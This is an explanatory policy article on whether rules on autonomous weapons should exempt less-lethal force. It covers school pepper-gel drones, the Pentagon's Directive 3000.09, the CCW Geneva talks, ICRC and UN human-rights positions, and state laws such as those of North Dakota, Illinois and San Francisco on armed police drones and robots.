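# Should rules on autonomous weapons treat less-lethal force differently from lethal force?

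## What are less-lethal weapons, and what would it mean to exempt them from human control?

Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, pepper spray, tear gas and rubber bullets, are meant to stop or disperse people with a low, but not zero, risk of death. Police, prison staff and border forces use them far more than armies do. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. States have discussed such systems since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mostly focusing on machines that kill. Some rules on autonomous weapons therefore apply only to lethal force, and others set weaker requirements for machines that carry less-lethal weapons.

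Drones now going into American schools are close to the hard case. Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 of them for the 2026–27 school year, Blad (2026) reported in *Education Week*. When staff raise an alert by phone app or panic button, professional pilots remotely fly the drones out of storage boxes and down the hallways, according to Campus Security Today's *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (2026). The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and the company behind them aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds (Roebuck, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, 2026). As of May 2026, they had not yet faced a real attack, according to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

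At Deltona, people fly the drone and fire its gel. If software could pick out one figure in the hallway as the attacker from the camera feed and release the gel by itself, should a pilot still have to approve the shot? There is a real argument against requiring approval, because someone may die with every second of waiting, while a student sprayed by mistake will most likely recover. The argument is much weaker if the drone fires bullets, because the same mistake would kill the student. In both cases, the software has made the same error of taking a frightened teenager with a phone, or a plain-clothes officer, for a gunman. The dispute over exemptions is about how much the payload should matter when the judgement is the same.

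The school shooting is also close to the best case for the machine, because the threat is extreme and there is usually a single attacker. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, listed more ordinary settings in a 2014 report to the UN General Assembly: crowd control, prison perimeters, borders, pipelines and the pursuit of poachers. In these settings, the danger is often smaller and the person's intentions harder to read.

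### The weapons

The Taser is the best-known conducted energy weapon. It fires two barbed probes on thin wires. Electrical pulses between the probes make the person's muscles contract, and the person loses control of movement while the current flows. Officers can also press the device directly against the body, which mainly causes pain.

Chemical irritants inflame the eyes, skin and airways. The common ones are CS, the usual form of tear gas, and OC, the pepper extract in pepper spray. An officer can aim a hand-held spray at one person's face, but a grenade or canister spreads irritant over everyone in an area, whatever they are doing.

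Impact munitions are rubber, plastic, foam or bean-bag projectiles meant to hurt without penetrating the body. Some products belong to two families. A pepper ball strikes like a small projectile and then bursts into irritant powder. Blad describes the school drones as able to shoot pepper balls and also to ram a suspect at high speed, which is a blunt impact without a munition.

*United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) avoids the older term "non-lethal" because the use of any weapon can be fatal. "Less-lethal" describes an intention and a usual outcome rather than a fixed physical property. A foam round that bruises a thigh can fracture a skull, and it hits harder from three metres than from thirty. Tear gas thins out in an open square but accumulates in a closed room, and Heyns warned that it can also set off a stampede. He gave the example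 of a Taser used on someone standing on a wall, who may be hurt more by the fall than by the current. The target's health also matters. British government advisers, whom UN Human Rights cites, judged that people with heart disease or certain drugs in their system may be more prone to cardiac effects from a Taser.

The person firing a less-lethal weapon mostly decides the range, the dose and where on the body it hits. An officer who aims low, or holds fire because the target is on a ladder, helps keep the weapon less lethal. If software takes over those choices, whether the weapon remains less lethal depends on how well the software makes them. A legislator who exempts an autonomous Taser because Tasers seldom kill is relying on a record set by human users, who aimed the weapon and sometimes held fire.

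### Remote-controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous

It is more useful to ask whether a human or the machine does each of four jobs than to call an armed drone or police robot "autonomous": detecting people, selecting one as the target, deciding to use force on that person now, and firing. People often apply the word to any such machine, even though a human may control everything except its movement.

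| | Detects | Selects | Decides | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | Human, through a camera | Human | Human | Human, by remote trigger |
| Semi-autonomous | Software, often with a human watching | Software proposes a target, or a human picks one and software tracks it | Human | Human, or the machine on a human's order |
| Autonomous, supervised | Software | Software | Software, unless a human stops it in time | Machine |
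| Autonomous, unsupervised | Software | Software | Software | Machine |

The most important distinction is between the second row and the third, and it depends on what happens if the pilot does nothing. A semi-autonomous drone releases the gel only if the pilot approves, while a supervised autonomous drone releases it unless the pilot intervenes. The pilot may see the same screen in both cases, with the same box drawn around the same figure.

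The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a human activates it, force is triggered by sensor readings that match a generalized "target profile", such as a shape, a heat signature or a pattern of movement. The person who switched the system on does not know exactly whom it will strike, or when, or where. Autonomy in other functions is not enough, so the definition excludes a drone that steers itself through the school but waits for the pilot's order to use force. It also excludes one that only stays locked on to a person the pilot has chosen. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) uses much the same test, which is whether force is triggered by sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command".

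Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition because a footstep sets it off and no person chooses the target. In his 2014 United Nations report, Heyns described a less-lethal German system that automatically released doses of tear gas when an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. Such a system needs little more than a sensor and a valve, so a rule confined to "AI weapons" would not cover it.

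In the table, "decides" is shorthand. A human still chooses to buy the system, switch it on and leave it running, and the ICRC insists that humans still make the decision to attack and answer for it. The machine takes over the last step, applying force to a particular person at a particular moment.

### Three things an exemption can remove

A human-control requirement is a rule that a person must decide on, supervise or be able to stop a machine's use of force. "Exempting" less-lethal weapons from such a requirement can mean at least three things, and arguments about exemptions go wrong when the two sides have different meanings in mind.

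An exemption can take a weapon out of a rule altogether, usually through a definition rather than an explicit exemption clause. If a treaty or a city ordinance governs only "lethal" autonomous weapons, it doesn't cover the drone with pepper gel, so none of its safeguards apply to that drone, including the human decision and whatever testing, reporting or record-keeping the drafters required. Heyns wrote about "lethal autonomous robots" before 2014, but he later told the United Nations that the word "lethal" unduly restricted the discussion and left out policing. San Francisco's 2022 policy is limited in this way, since it bans police only from using deadly force through robots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wants such policies to bar robots and drones from using pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers as well. When coverage depends on payload, changing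 the payload can also change whether the rule applies to a machine. The Shadowhawk, an American drone in Heyns's survey, could carry a shotgun, grenade launchers or a long-range Taser projectile, so a rule on lethal force could cover the same aircraft with one payload but not another.

A narrower exemption leaves the weapon under the rule but drops the high-level approval that other systems need before anyone builds or fields them. In that review, senior officials can ask about things an operator can't check while using the weapon: how often the software mistakes a phone for a gun, what the drone does when the radio link fails, and whether a software update could change whom it targets. Without the review, a human may still have to approve each shot, but the pilot will be relying on a red box on a screen to identify the target, and senior officials may never have asked how accurate it is.

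The third possibility is to drop the human decision at each use. Officials may have carefully examined and certified the drone, but it then fires without waiting for anyone's approval. This is what most people picture when they hear the word "exemption", though other controls can remain. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, sorts measures of control into three kinds: limits on the weapon (its targets, how long and over how large an area it operates, and how it can be switched off), limits on the environment (such as keeping civilians out), and human supervision with the power to intervene. It concludes that a combination of all three is necessary. A school could let the drone spray without approval, but only after a human had confirmed gunfire, only for ten minutes,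 only in one wing, and with a pilot able to abort. The same software on permanent patrol at a border fence would be under far less control, though neither case would involve a human decision at each use.

However, the environmental limits are poorly suited to less-lethal weapons. Boulanin and colleagues were writing about armed conflict, where a commander can sometimes keep civilians away from an anti-missile gun. Police use pepper spray and rubber bullets on civilians, so civilians are necessarily present.

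The three exemptions can come separately or together, and one can unintentionally lead to another. If officials examine how much a machine decides only during the approval process, waiving that process for less-lethal systems means they never check whether a person or the machine decides to fire.

### War and law enforcement

The judgment a human is supposed to make depends on which body of law applies. In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, even if those combatants are not threatening anyone at that moment. But they may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and they may not attack anyone who is wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC thinks these conditions already make it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people, because a target profile fixed in advance cannot keep up with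 rapid changes in a person's status.

In law enforcement, nobody is a lawful target because of their status alone. Officers may use force only when non-violent means appear ineffective, only as much as is strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose, and only in proportion to the threat or offence. UN Human Rights says, for example, that officers may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury merely to make a passively resisting person obey an order. A system that detects "person in prohibited area" may not distinguish a demonstrator sitting in the road from one swinging an iron bar, even though the legal limits on force differ and rubber bullets may be unlawful against the seated demonstrator.

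Heyns told the United Nations in 2014 that even force unlikely to kill must be the minimum the circumstances require. He feared that officials would rely on the label "less lethal" and stop asking whether they needed that much force. He also thought that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to weigh the individual case, including what the person intends. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he said when presenting the report that remotely controlled machines "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping those who need it, and that weapons whose on-board computers decide on force were even more troubling.

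The task determines which standards apply, whether soldiers or police carry it out. Soldiers who run a checkpoint or disperse a crowd are doing law enforcement, so the UN Human Rights guidance covers them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it at home. But diplomats have approached autonomous weapons mainly through the law of war because they have met under the CCW, as Human Rights Watch observed in a 2025 report. The ICRC paper does not cover law enforcement.

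Most autonomous weapons now in military use target objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, whereas police weapons exist almost entirely to apply force to people. Amnesty International concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans would therefore exclude them from law enforcement completely. It also holds that existing human rights law already reserves the decision to use force, lethal or less lethal, to a human being. UN Human Rights takes a less absolute position. Its guidance calls for "an appropriate measure of human control", but would let a state authorise a less-lethal weapon that applies force autonomously if the state can ensure that the weapon's ordinary use complies with the law. For the drone in the hallway, the state would have to show in advance that software can determine when force is necessary, whom to use it against, and the minimum amount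 needed.

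## Do military and international rules on autonomous weapons cover less-lethal force?

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons explicitly covers less-lethal force. The CCW talks in Geneva have moved towards covering it too, despite the word "lethal" in their title. But the clearest United Nations prohibition on autonomous weapons at protests applies only to lethal force. None of these texts bans an autonomous Taser outright.

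### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers the use of "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It binds only the department and the armed forces under it, so it would govern an Army robot guarding a base but not the pepper-gel drones at Deltona High School. Kinetic force comes from something hitting the target, such as a bullet or a bean-bag round, while non-kinetic force works by other means, such as radio jamming, heat or light. The directive's glossary defines none of these words. A separate Pentagon directive describes non-lethal weapons as those designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths and permanent injuries, so the term describes what the designers intended, as "less-lethal" does in policing.

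The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or mines, among other things. It therefore excludes the simplest victim-activated weapons, which the ICRC counts as autonomous.

Every weapon within the scope must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually. The primer also reports that the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ from one weapon to the next. An autonomous Taser or an autonomous rifle could therefore meet the requirement without anyone approving each shot.

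The stricter control is a senior review, in addition to the testing and legal checks that all these weapons undergo. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. The vice chairman, the policy under secretary and the under secretary for acquisition must then approve it before anyone fields it. At the first stage, the reviewers check, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the time and area the commander intends and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. At the second, they look for test results from realistic conditions, a way to monitor changes in the weapon's use and surroundings, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways.

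The Department of Defense frees four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and engage only equipment;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and engage only equipment;
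- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against "materiel targets", which means equipment and not people.

Only the last exemption requires the force to be non-lethal, and a weapon must meet all three of its conditions. An autonomous Taser aimed at people would not qualify because of its target, even if lawyers decided that a current delivered through barbed probes is not "kinetic". The table applies the exemptions to some hypothetical weapons.

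| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous jammer that cuts the radio links of hostile drones | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic and aimed at equipment |
| Autonomous launcher that fires nets at drones | Yes, unless an operator supervises it while it defends a base, vehicle or ship from attack | The net hits its target, so the force is kinetic |
| Autonomous heat beam aimed at people | Yes | The targets are people |
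| Autonomous Taser aimed at people | Yes | The targets are people |
| Taser drone that fires only at people an operator has selected | No | Semi-autonomous, provided it has no autonomous mode |

The US military's Active Denial System is a heat beam that uses millimetre waves to heat the outer layer of people's skin until they move away. It is non-lethal by design and not kinetic, so an autonomous version would need senior review only because the exemption also requires the target to be equipment.

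The Taser drone in the last row is exempt from review because an operator selects the targets, and a drone with a rifle would be exempt for the same reason. On a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and choose the moment to fire. The operator must keep control over which individuals or "specific target groups" the weapon engages. The Department of Defense gives a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships as examples of such a group, and rules out a general class of target, so an operator could not select "intruders". The examples all come from conventional warfare, so it is hard to tell whether an operator could select forty demonstrators at a gate as one group and leave the software to time each shot.

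The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same scope clause as the 2023 version and similar exemptions. Its example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment was "some forms of electronic attack", which suggests that the drafters had jammers in mind rather than riot control. It exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", where the 2023 version refers to materiel targets. Both versions allow autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve them. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits.

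Two safeguards did change. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that it would not pick new targets on its own if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but it limits the exemption from senior review to weapons with no intended autonomous mode, so a drone built to carry on alone after losing its link would need that review. The 2012 text allowed the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review within it. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although a separate clause still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. The department must now tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

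### When an approved weapon changes

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 rules, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if substantial changes take it outside what officials approved. These can be changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures expected from an enemy. Turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires senior review unless an exemption applies. Commanders must go back for approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

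An autonomous Army device that dazzles the cameras of hostile drones with bright light would qualify for the exemption because it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. If a software update let it dazzle people as well, it would lose the exemption and need senior approval.

The directive is less clear about a change of ammunition. For example, a unit might want to load bullets into an autonomous sentry that officials approved to fire bean-bag rounds at intruders. A change of payload is not among the five changes that trigger a new review. Officials would probably treat the switch as a change of mission, but someone would have to argue for that, and the directive does not define a "substantial" difference. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks.

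These rules may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. By law, the department must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons. Deleting just the words "against materiel targets" from the last exemption would free an autonomous heat beam aimed at people from senior review.

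### The word "lethal" in the Geneva talks

In 2023, CCW states told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Lethal" has been in the talks' title for years, and states have disagreed about whether it should limit what they discuss. China wanted it to, and its 2018 position paper listed lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill, first among the basic characteristics of these weapons. That test would leave out a drone armed only with pepper spray. Heyns wanted the word dropped, and the ICRC and Human Rights Watch usually just write "autonomous weapons".

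The law of armed conflict gives even those who care only about war a reason to avoid limiting the rules to lethal force. It protects civilians from injury as well as death, and it protects civilian objects. If an autonomous weapon wrecks an empty ambulance, the attack may still be unlawful even though it killed nobody.

The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept "lethal" in the name but removed most of the word's effect. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the December 2025 draft dropped an earlier definition of "lethal" and replaced "death" with "loss of life". The draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those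 tasks. The description sets no minimum level of harm, and a sub-clause adds that a system still counts even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example "to cause injury" or to damage objects.

The sub-clause clearly covers an armed drone that shoots out a truck's tyres, but it may not cover a drone that carries only a Taser. A lawyer could argue that the sub-clause concerns lethal systems put to non-lethal use, and that the Taser drone is not a lethal system.

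In den Bosch's explanation in September 2026 favours the wider reading. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that neither the purpose for which a system was designed nor its primary function matters. Some delegations had proposed definitions based on purpose or function, but the group had not adopted them. A purpose test could have let a manufacturer exclude a drone from the definition by showing that it was built to stop people, not kill them. That argument fails under the capability test if the drone can select and engage a target by itself.

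A state could still ask for a less-lethal exemption later, because the December draft leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". The draft also deals with armed conflict, so it would not cover police at a demonstration. Its opening words limit the description to the scope of the CCW, though they are in square brackets because states had not agreed on them. Nearly all the draft's obligations restate or apply the law of war.

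Even if these rules covered less-lethal weapons, they would not require a human decision on every shot. The draft from the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and suggests limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, as well as a way to switch the system off in time. Türkiye told the group that it did not take such language to require constant, direct human control. The draft's provision on modifications, though, suits less-lethal weapons better than the American directive's does. It calls on states to review changes that significantly affect how systems select targets "or their anticipated effects", which would plainly include a switch from bean-bag rounds to bullets.

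The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a definition, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

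Those negotiations did not happen. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, and at the Review Conference in November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

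The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For less-lethal weapons, the outcome is a broad definition in a non-binding report. Any state can try to narrow that definition, and keeping it requires agreement from all the others.

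### The ICRC's line between people and objects

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a rule that applies regardless of how much harm a weapon does. It would prohibit states from developing or using systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and systems whose target profile represents people. It would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks or warships. That excludes a bus that soldiers are using temporarily, which could be carrying civilians a few hours later.

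The words about presence, proximity and contact closely follow the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. It covers mines that will "incapacitate, injure or kill" a person, so it bans mines built only to maim as well as those built to kill. The comparison suits autonomous less-lethal weapons well because nobody looks at the victim before a mine goes off either.

Most of the ICRC's reasons concern the battlefield, where it doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. That argument is strongest when the weapon kills, since a soldier who is shocked with a Taser while surrendering can still be taken prisoner. But the ICRC also warns that anti-personnel systems, once developed, may spread to law enforcement, where their use would likely be incompatible with human rights law. That law limits the use of Tasers as well as guns.

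The ICRC wrote its proposed ban as an addition to the expert group's text, so it prohibits certain "LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). If states later narrowed that term to weapons designed to kill, the ban would not cover an autonomous Taser sentry, even though a person's presence triggers the weapon. This helps explain why the ICRC insists that states must not weaken the definition or reduce its scope. States have not reached consensus on the ban, and the ICRC says that omitting it significantly undermines the draft.

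The Pentagon and the ICRC both distinguish autonomous weapons that target people from those that target equipment. An American officer who wants one that targets people needs approval from three senior officials, whereas the ICRC's rule would ban it.

### What human rights bodies have said

Human rights law governs police use of force. Two of the main texts are general comments by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. General comments interpret the treaty. They are not binding in themselves, but courts and governments give them weight.

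General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, bars law enforcement at assemblies from using fully autonomous weapons systems "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants without ...". The ban is limited to lethal force. On a plain reading, it stops police from sending out a robot that could shoot demonstrators by itself, but not one that could only spray them.

A demonstrator's lawyer could answer that a rubber bullet to the head can kill, as can tear gas in a closed room, so a machine that can make those mistakes can arguably use lethal force. The argument is reasonable, but it would extend the sentence to almost every less-lethal weapon, and the Committee could have done that more simply by leaving out the word "lethal".

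Other parts of General Comment 37 do restrict less-lethal weapons, whether a person or a machine fires them. It says police should use tear gas and water cannon only as a last resort, after a verbal warning and an adequate chance for people to disperse, and should not use tear gas in confined spaces. An autonomous gas dispenser could easily play a recorded warning, but it would be much harder for it to detect whether people at the back of the crowd had heard it or whether the side street they were heading for was blocked.

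General Comment 36, from 2018, concerns the right to life, and its passage on autonomous weapons does not use the word "lethal". The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" should not be developed or put into operation, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life and other relevant international law. The restriction is conditional, and the state has to show that it has met the condition.

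The same comment applies the right to life to less-lethal weapons, including Tasers and rubber or foam bullets. It calls for strict independent testing of these weapons and for monitoring of their effect on the right to life. It would restrict them to officers with appropriate training, and to situations where less harmful measures have failed or clearly would not work. The Committee's training requirement assumes a human user, so a government that wanted to deploy an autonomous Taser would have to explain what the equivalent was for software.

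The UN Human Rights guidance would let a state authorise an autonomous less-lethal weapon if the state can ensure that the weapon's ordinary use is lawful. Together, the guidance and General Comment 37 come close to creating a less-lethal exemption at protests, because they bar autonomous lethal force completely but permit other autonomous force on certain conditions. The permission is narrow because the state must still satisfy every rule on necessity and proportionality. The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon aimed at people could meet those rules, and Amnesty International holds that it could not.

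### Two treaties that do not depend on death

States have restricted weapons for reasons other than killing before, including under the CCW. The convention's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have indiscriminate effects, and does not mention death. In 1995, its members added a protocol prohibiting the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. These lasers would leave most victims alive, but states banned them because the injury is severe and irreversible, and did so before armies widely used them.

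The protocol is also narrow because it depends on the weapon's design. It does not prohibit lasers that dazzle temporarily or lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind a person by accident. Armies must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use such lasers. For a dazzler, that partly means controlling its power and distance from the person's eyes. If the Army's camera-dazzling device began to target people, software would control the power and distance.

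The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention counts a chemical as toxic if it can cause death, permanent harm or merely "temporary incapacitation". It separately defines riot control agents, such as tear gas and pepper spray, as chemicals that irritate the senses or disable people physically, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. The convention allows police to use these agents at home but bans armies from using them "as a method of warfare".

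Soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not use tear gas on him. One reason is that troops who see a cloud drifting towards them can't tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that tear gas can make lethal force more effective. American forces in Vietnam used it to drive fighters out of bunkers and tunnels, which exposed them to gunfire. The United States still reads the ban more narrowly than many other countries, and a 1975 executive order allows its forces some defensive uses meant to save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war.

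The ban applies regardless of how much control a human has over the weapon. An army that used CS against enemy troops to win a battle would break the convention whether a soldier or a sensor released it. If a domestic prison installed the same dispenser on its perimeter fence, the convention would allow the gas for law enforcement, and human rights law and national legislation would govern whether a sensor could release it.

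## What do laws on armed police drones and robots say about less-lethal weapons?

Most American laws and bills on armed police machines regulate which weapons a machine may carry, but not whether a person must fire them. Of those compared here, only North Dakota's law requires human control of less-lethal weapons, although the state is best known for exempting them. Illinois bans both lethal and less-lethal weapons on police drones, so it doesn't need a rule about who fires them. Two bills in Congress would remove barriers to Taser drones without requiring a person to fire the Taser.

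| Law or bill | Status | Less-lethal weapons on police machines | Separate rule on autonomous firing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, HB 1613 | In force since 2025 | Allows them on drones and robots | Yes, a human must control them remotely |
| Illinois, Public Act 103-101 | In force since 2023 | Bans them on drones but does not cover ground robots | No |
| San Francisco robot policy | In place since 2022 | Bans only deadly force | No |
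| California, AB 2681 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Would have banned them | No |
| Massachusetts, H.5444 | Passed the House in May 2026, but not the Senate | Would ban their use against people | No |
| US federal law, section 363 | In force since 2018 | Bans them on drones if they count as "dangerous", unless the aviation regulator approves | No |
| US bills H.R. 3598 and S. 4309 | In committee | Would create a route to approval | No |
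| Canadian aviation regulations | In force | Require a special certificate if a drone's payload could injure people | No |

The US Constitution separately forbids police from using excessive force with any weapon. Courts usually apply that rule after someone has been hurt, while these laws set in advance which machines police may use.

### North Dakota's exemption and its remote-control rule

In 2015, Rick Becker, a North Dakota state representative, introduced a bill that would have banned all weapons on police drones. A lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones*. The final law banned only "lethal weapons". The Robot Report quoted Becker as saying afterwards, "I wish it was any weapon".

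The same article called North Dakota the first state to legalize armed police drones, which is true only in a loose sense. The law banned lethal weapons on drones and did not mention less-lethal ones such as Tasers and tear gas, which kept whatever legal status they already had. Still, a police chief could reasonably infer from the amendment that legislators had considered a full ban and decided against it.

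The exemption depended on the word "lethal", and Becker tried to remove it in 2019. His proposal, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231*, would have banned "any lethal, less lethal, or nonlethal weapons". He told a committee that he had listed both "less lethal" and "nonlethal" because police use the first term and legislators tend to use the second, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *HB 1231* (2019). He was also willing to just delete the word "lethal", which would have had the same effect. The proposal did not become law.

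Legislators returned to the subject in 2025. An early draft of the new bill restricted only deadly force by drones and robots, and the version that passed the House extended the ban on lethal weapons from drones to robots. Neither mentioned less-lethal weapons. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), the sheriff of Cass County objected that the local bomb squad's robot carried a "disruptor cannon" for neutralising explosives, so a ban on lethal weapons might force technicians to handle bombs themselves. A Senate committee rewrote the bill in April to address such objections and also added a rule on less-lethal weapons. Both chambers then passed the bill with no votes against, and the governor signed it on April 28, according to Open States' *HB 1613* (2025).

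Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), police may use a less-lethal weapon mounted on a drone or robot only if it is "controlled remotely and cannot be activated autonomously". Lethal weapons remain illegal on drones. Police may use a robot's lethal weapon only under the same remote control, and only to deal with a dangerous object or to prevent imminent death or serious injury where an officer could lawfully use lethal force.

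Less-lethal weapons are therefore exempt from the limits on what armed machines may be used for, and from a duty to document deployments that applies only to robots with lethal weapons, but they must still be under human control. Legislators can give police less-lethal machines without letting software decide when to fire.

The word "cannot" makes the rule stricter than an instruction to officers, because a drone with an autonomous firing mode would arguably break it even if the police had switched that mode off. Semi-autonomous drones are harder to classify. The law defines "remotely" as "directly controlled by human action and decisions". This probably allows software to suggest a target if a pilot approves the shot, but whether it allows software that also aims is debatable.

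The definitions have other weaknesses. A less-lethal weapon is one that creates no substantial risk of death or serious injury "when used by an individual with proper training", so the definition assumes a human user. A lethal weapon is one designed to cause death or serious injury. An impact munition designed only to cause pain, but likely to cause serious injury even when a trained person uses it, meets neither definition. Neither the remote-control rule nor the limits on lethal weapons would apply to it.

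### Illinois and San Francisco

Illinois avoids that problem by banning both lethal and less-lethal weapons on police drones, so nobody has to decide whether a particular foam round is dangerous enough to count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Use of weapons* (2023) prohibits police from equipping a drone with a firearm, weaponized laser, impact projectile, chemical irritant or "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon".

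The ban covers remote-controlled and autonomous drones, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Drones as First Responders Act* defines a drone as any aerial vehicle without a human operator on board. It doesn't cover ground robots, so this law would not stop an Illinois police department from putting the pepper gel it can't put on a drone on a four-legged robot, or from letting software release it.

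The ban also applies only to law enforcement agencies. The drones at Deltona High School come from a private company, so the ban might not cover a similar arrangement at an Illinois school if the company's own pilots flew the drones. A bill in the 2025–26 session would extend the ban to private people and companies, according to a summary from the Illinois General Assembly.

San Francisco's debate over police robots was about lethal force. A 2021 state law, AB 481, requires California police to get approval from local elected officials for their policies on drones, ground robots and many other kinds of equipment. In late 2022, the city's police proposed a policy that would have let them kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and no other use of force would do. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) cites a precedent in Dallas, where police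 killed a sniper in 2016 by detonating explosives carried by a robot. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy, but within days it reversed itself and voted unanimously for what The Robot Report called a temporary ban.

That ban covers deadly force, which California law defines as force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury. A bean-bag round fired by a robot at someone's head might qualify, but pepper spray ordinarily would not. The ban applies whether a person or the robot decides to use force, so it treats an autonomous pepper-spray robot the same as a remote-controlled one.

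A 2021 New York City bill combined the two approaches. It would have barred police from using robots armed with any weapon, or using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury. The second ban matters for unarmed robots that could hurt someone by ramming them. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other governments.

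### The California veto and the Massachusetts bill

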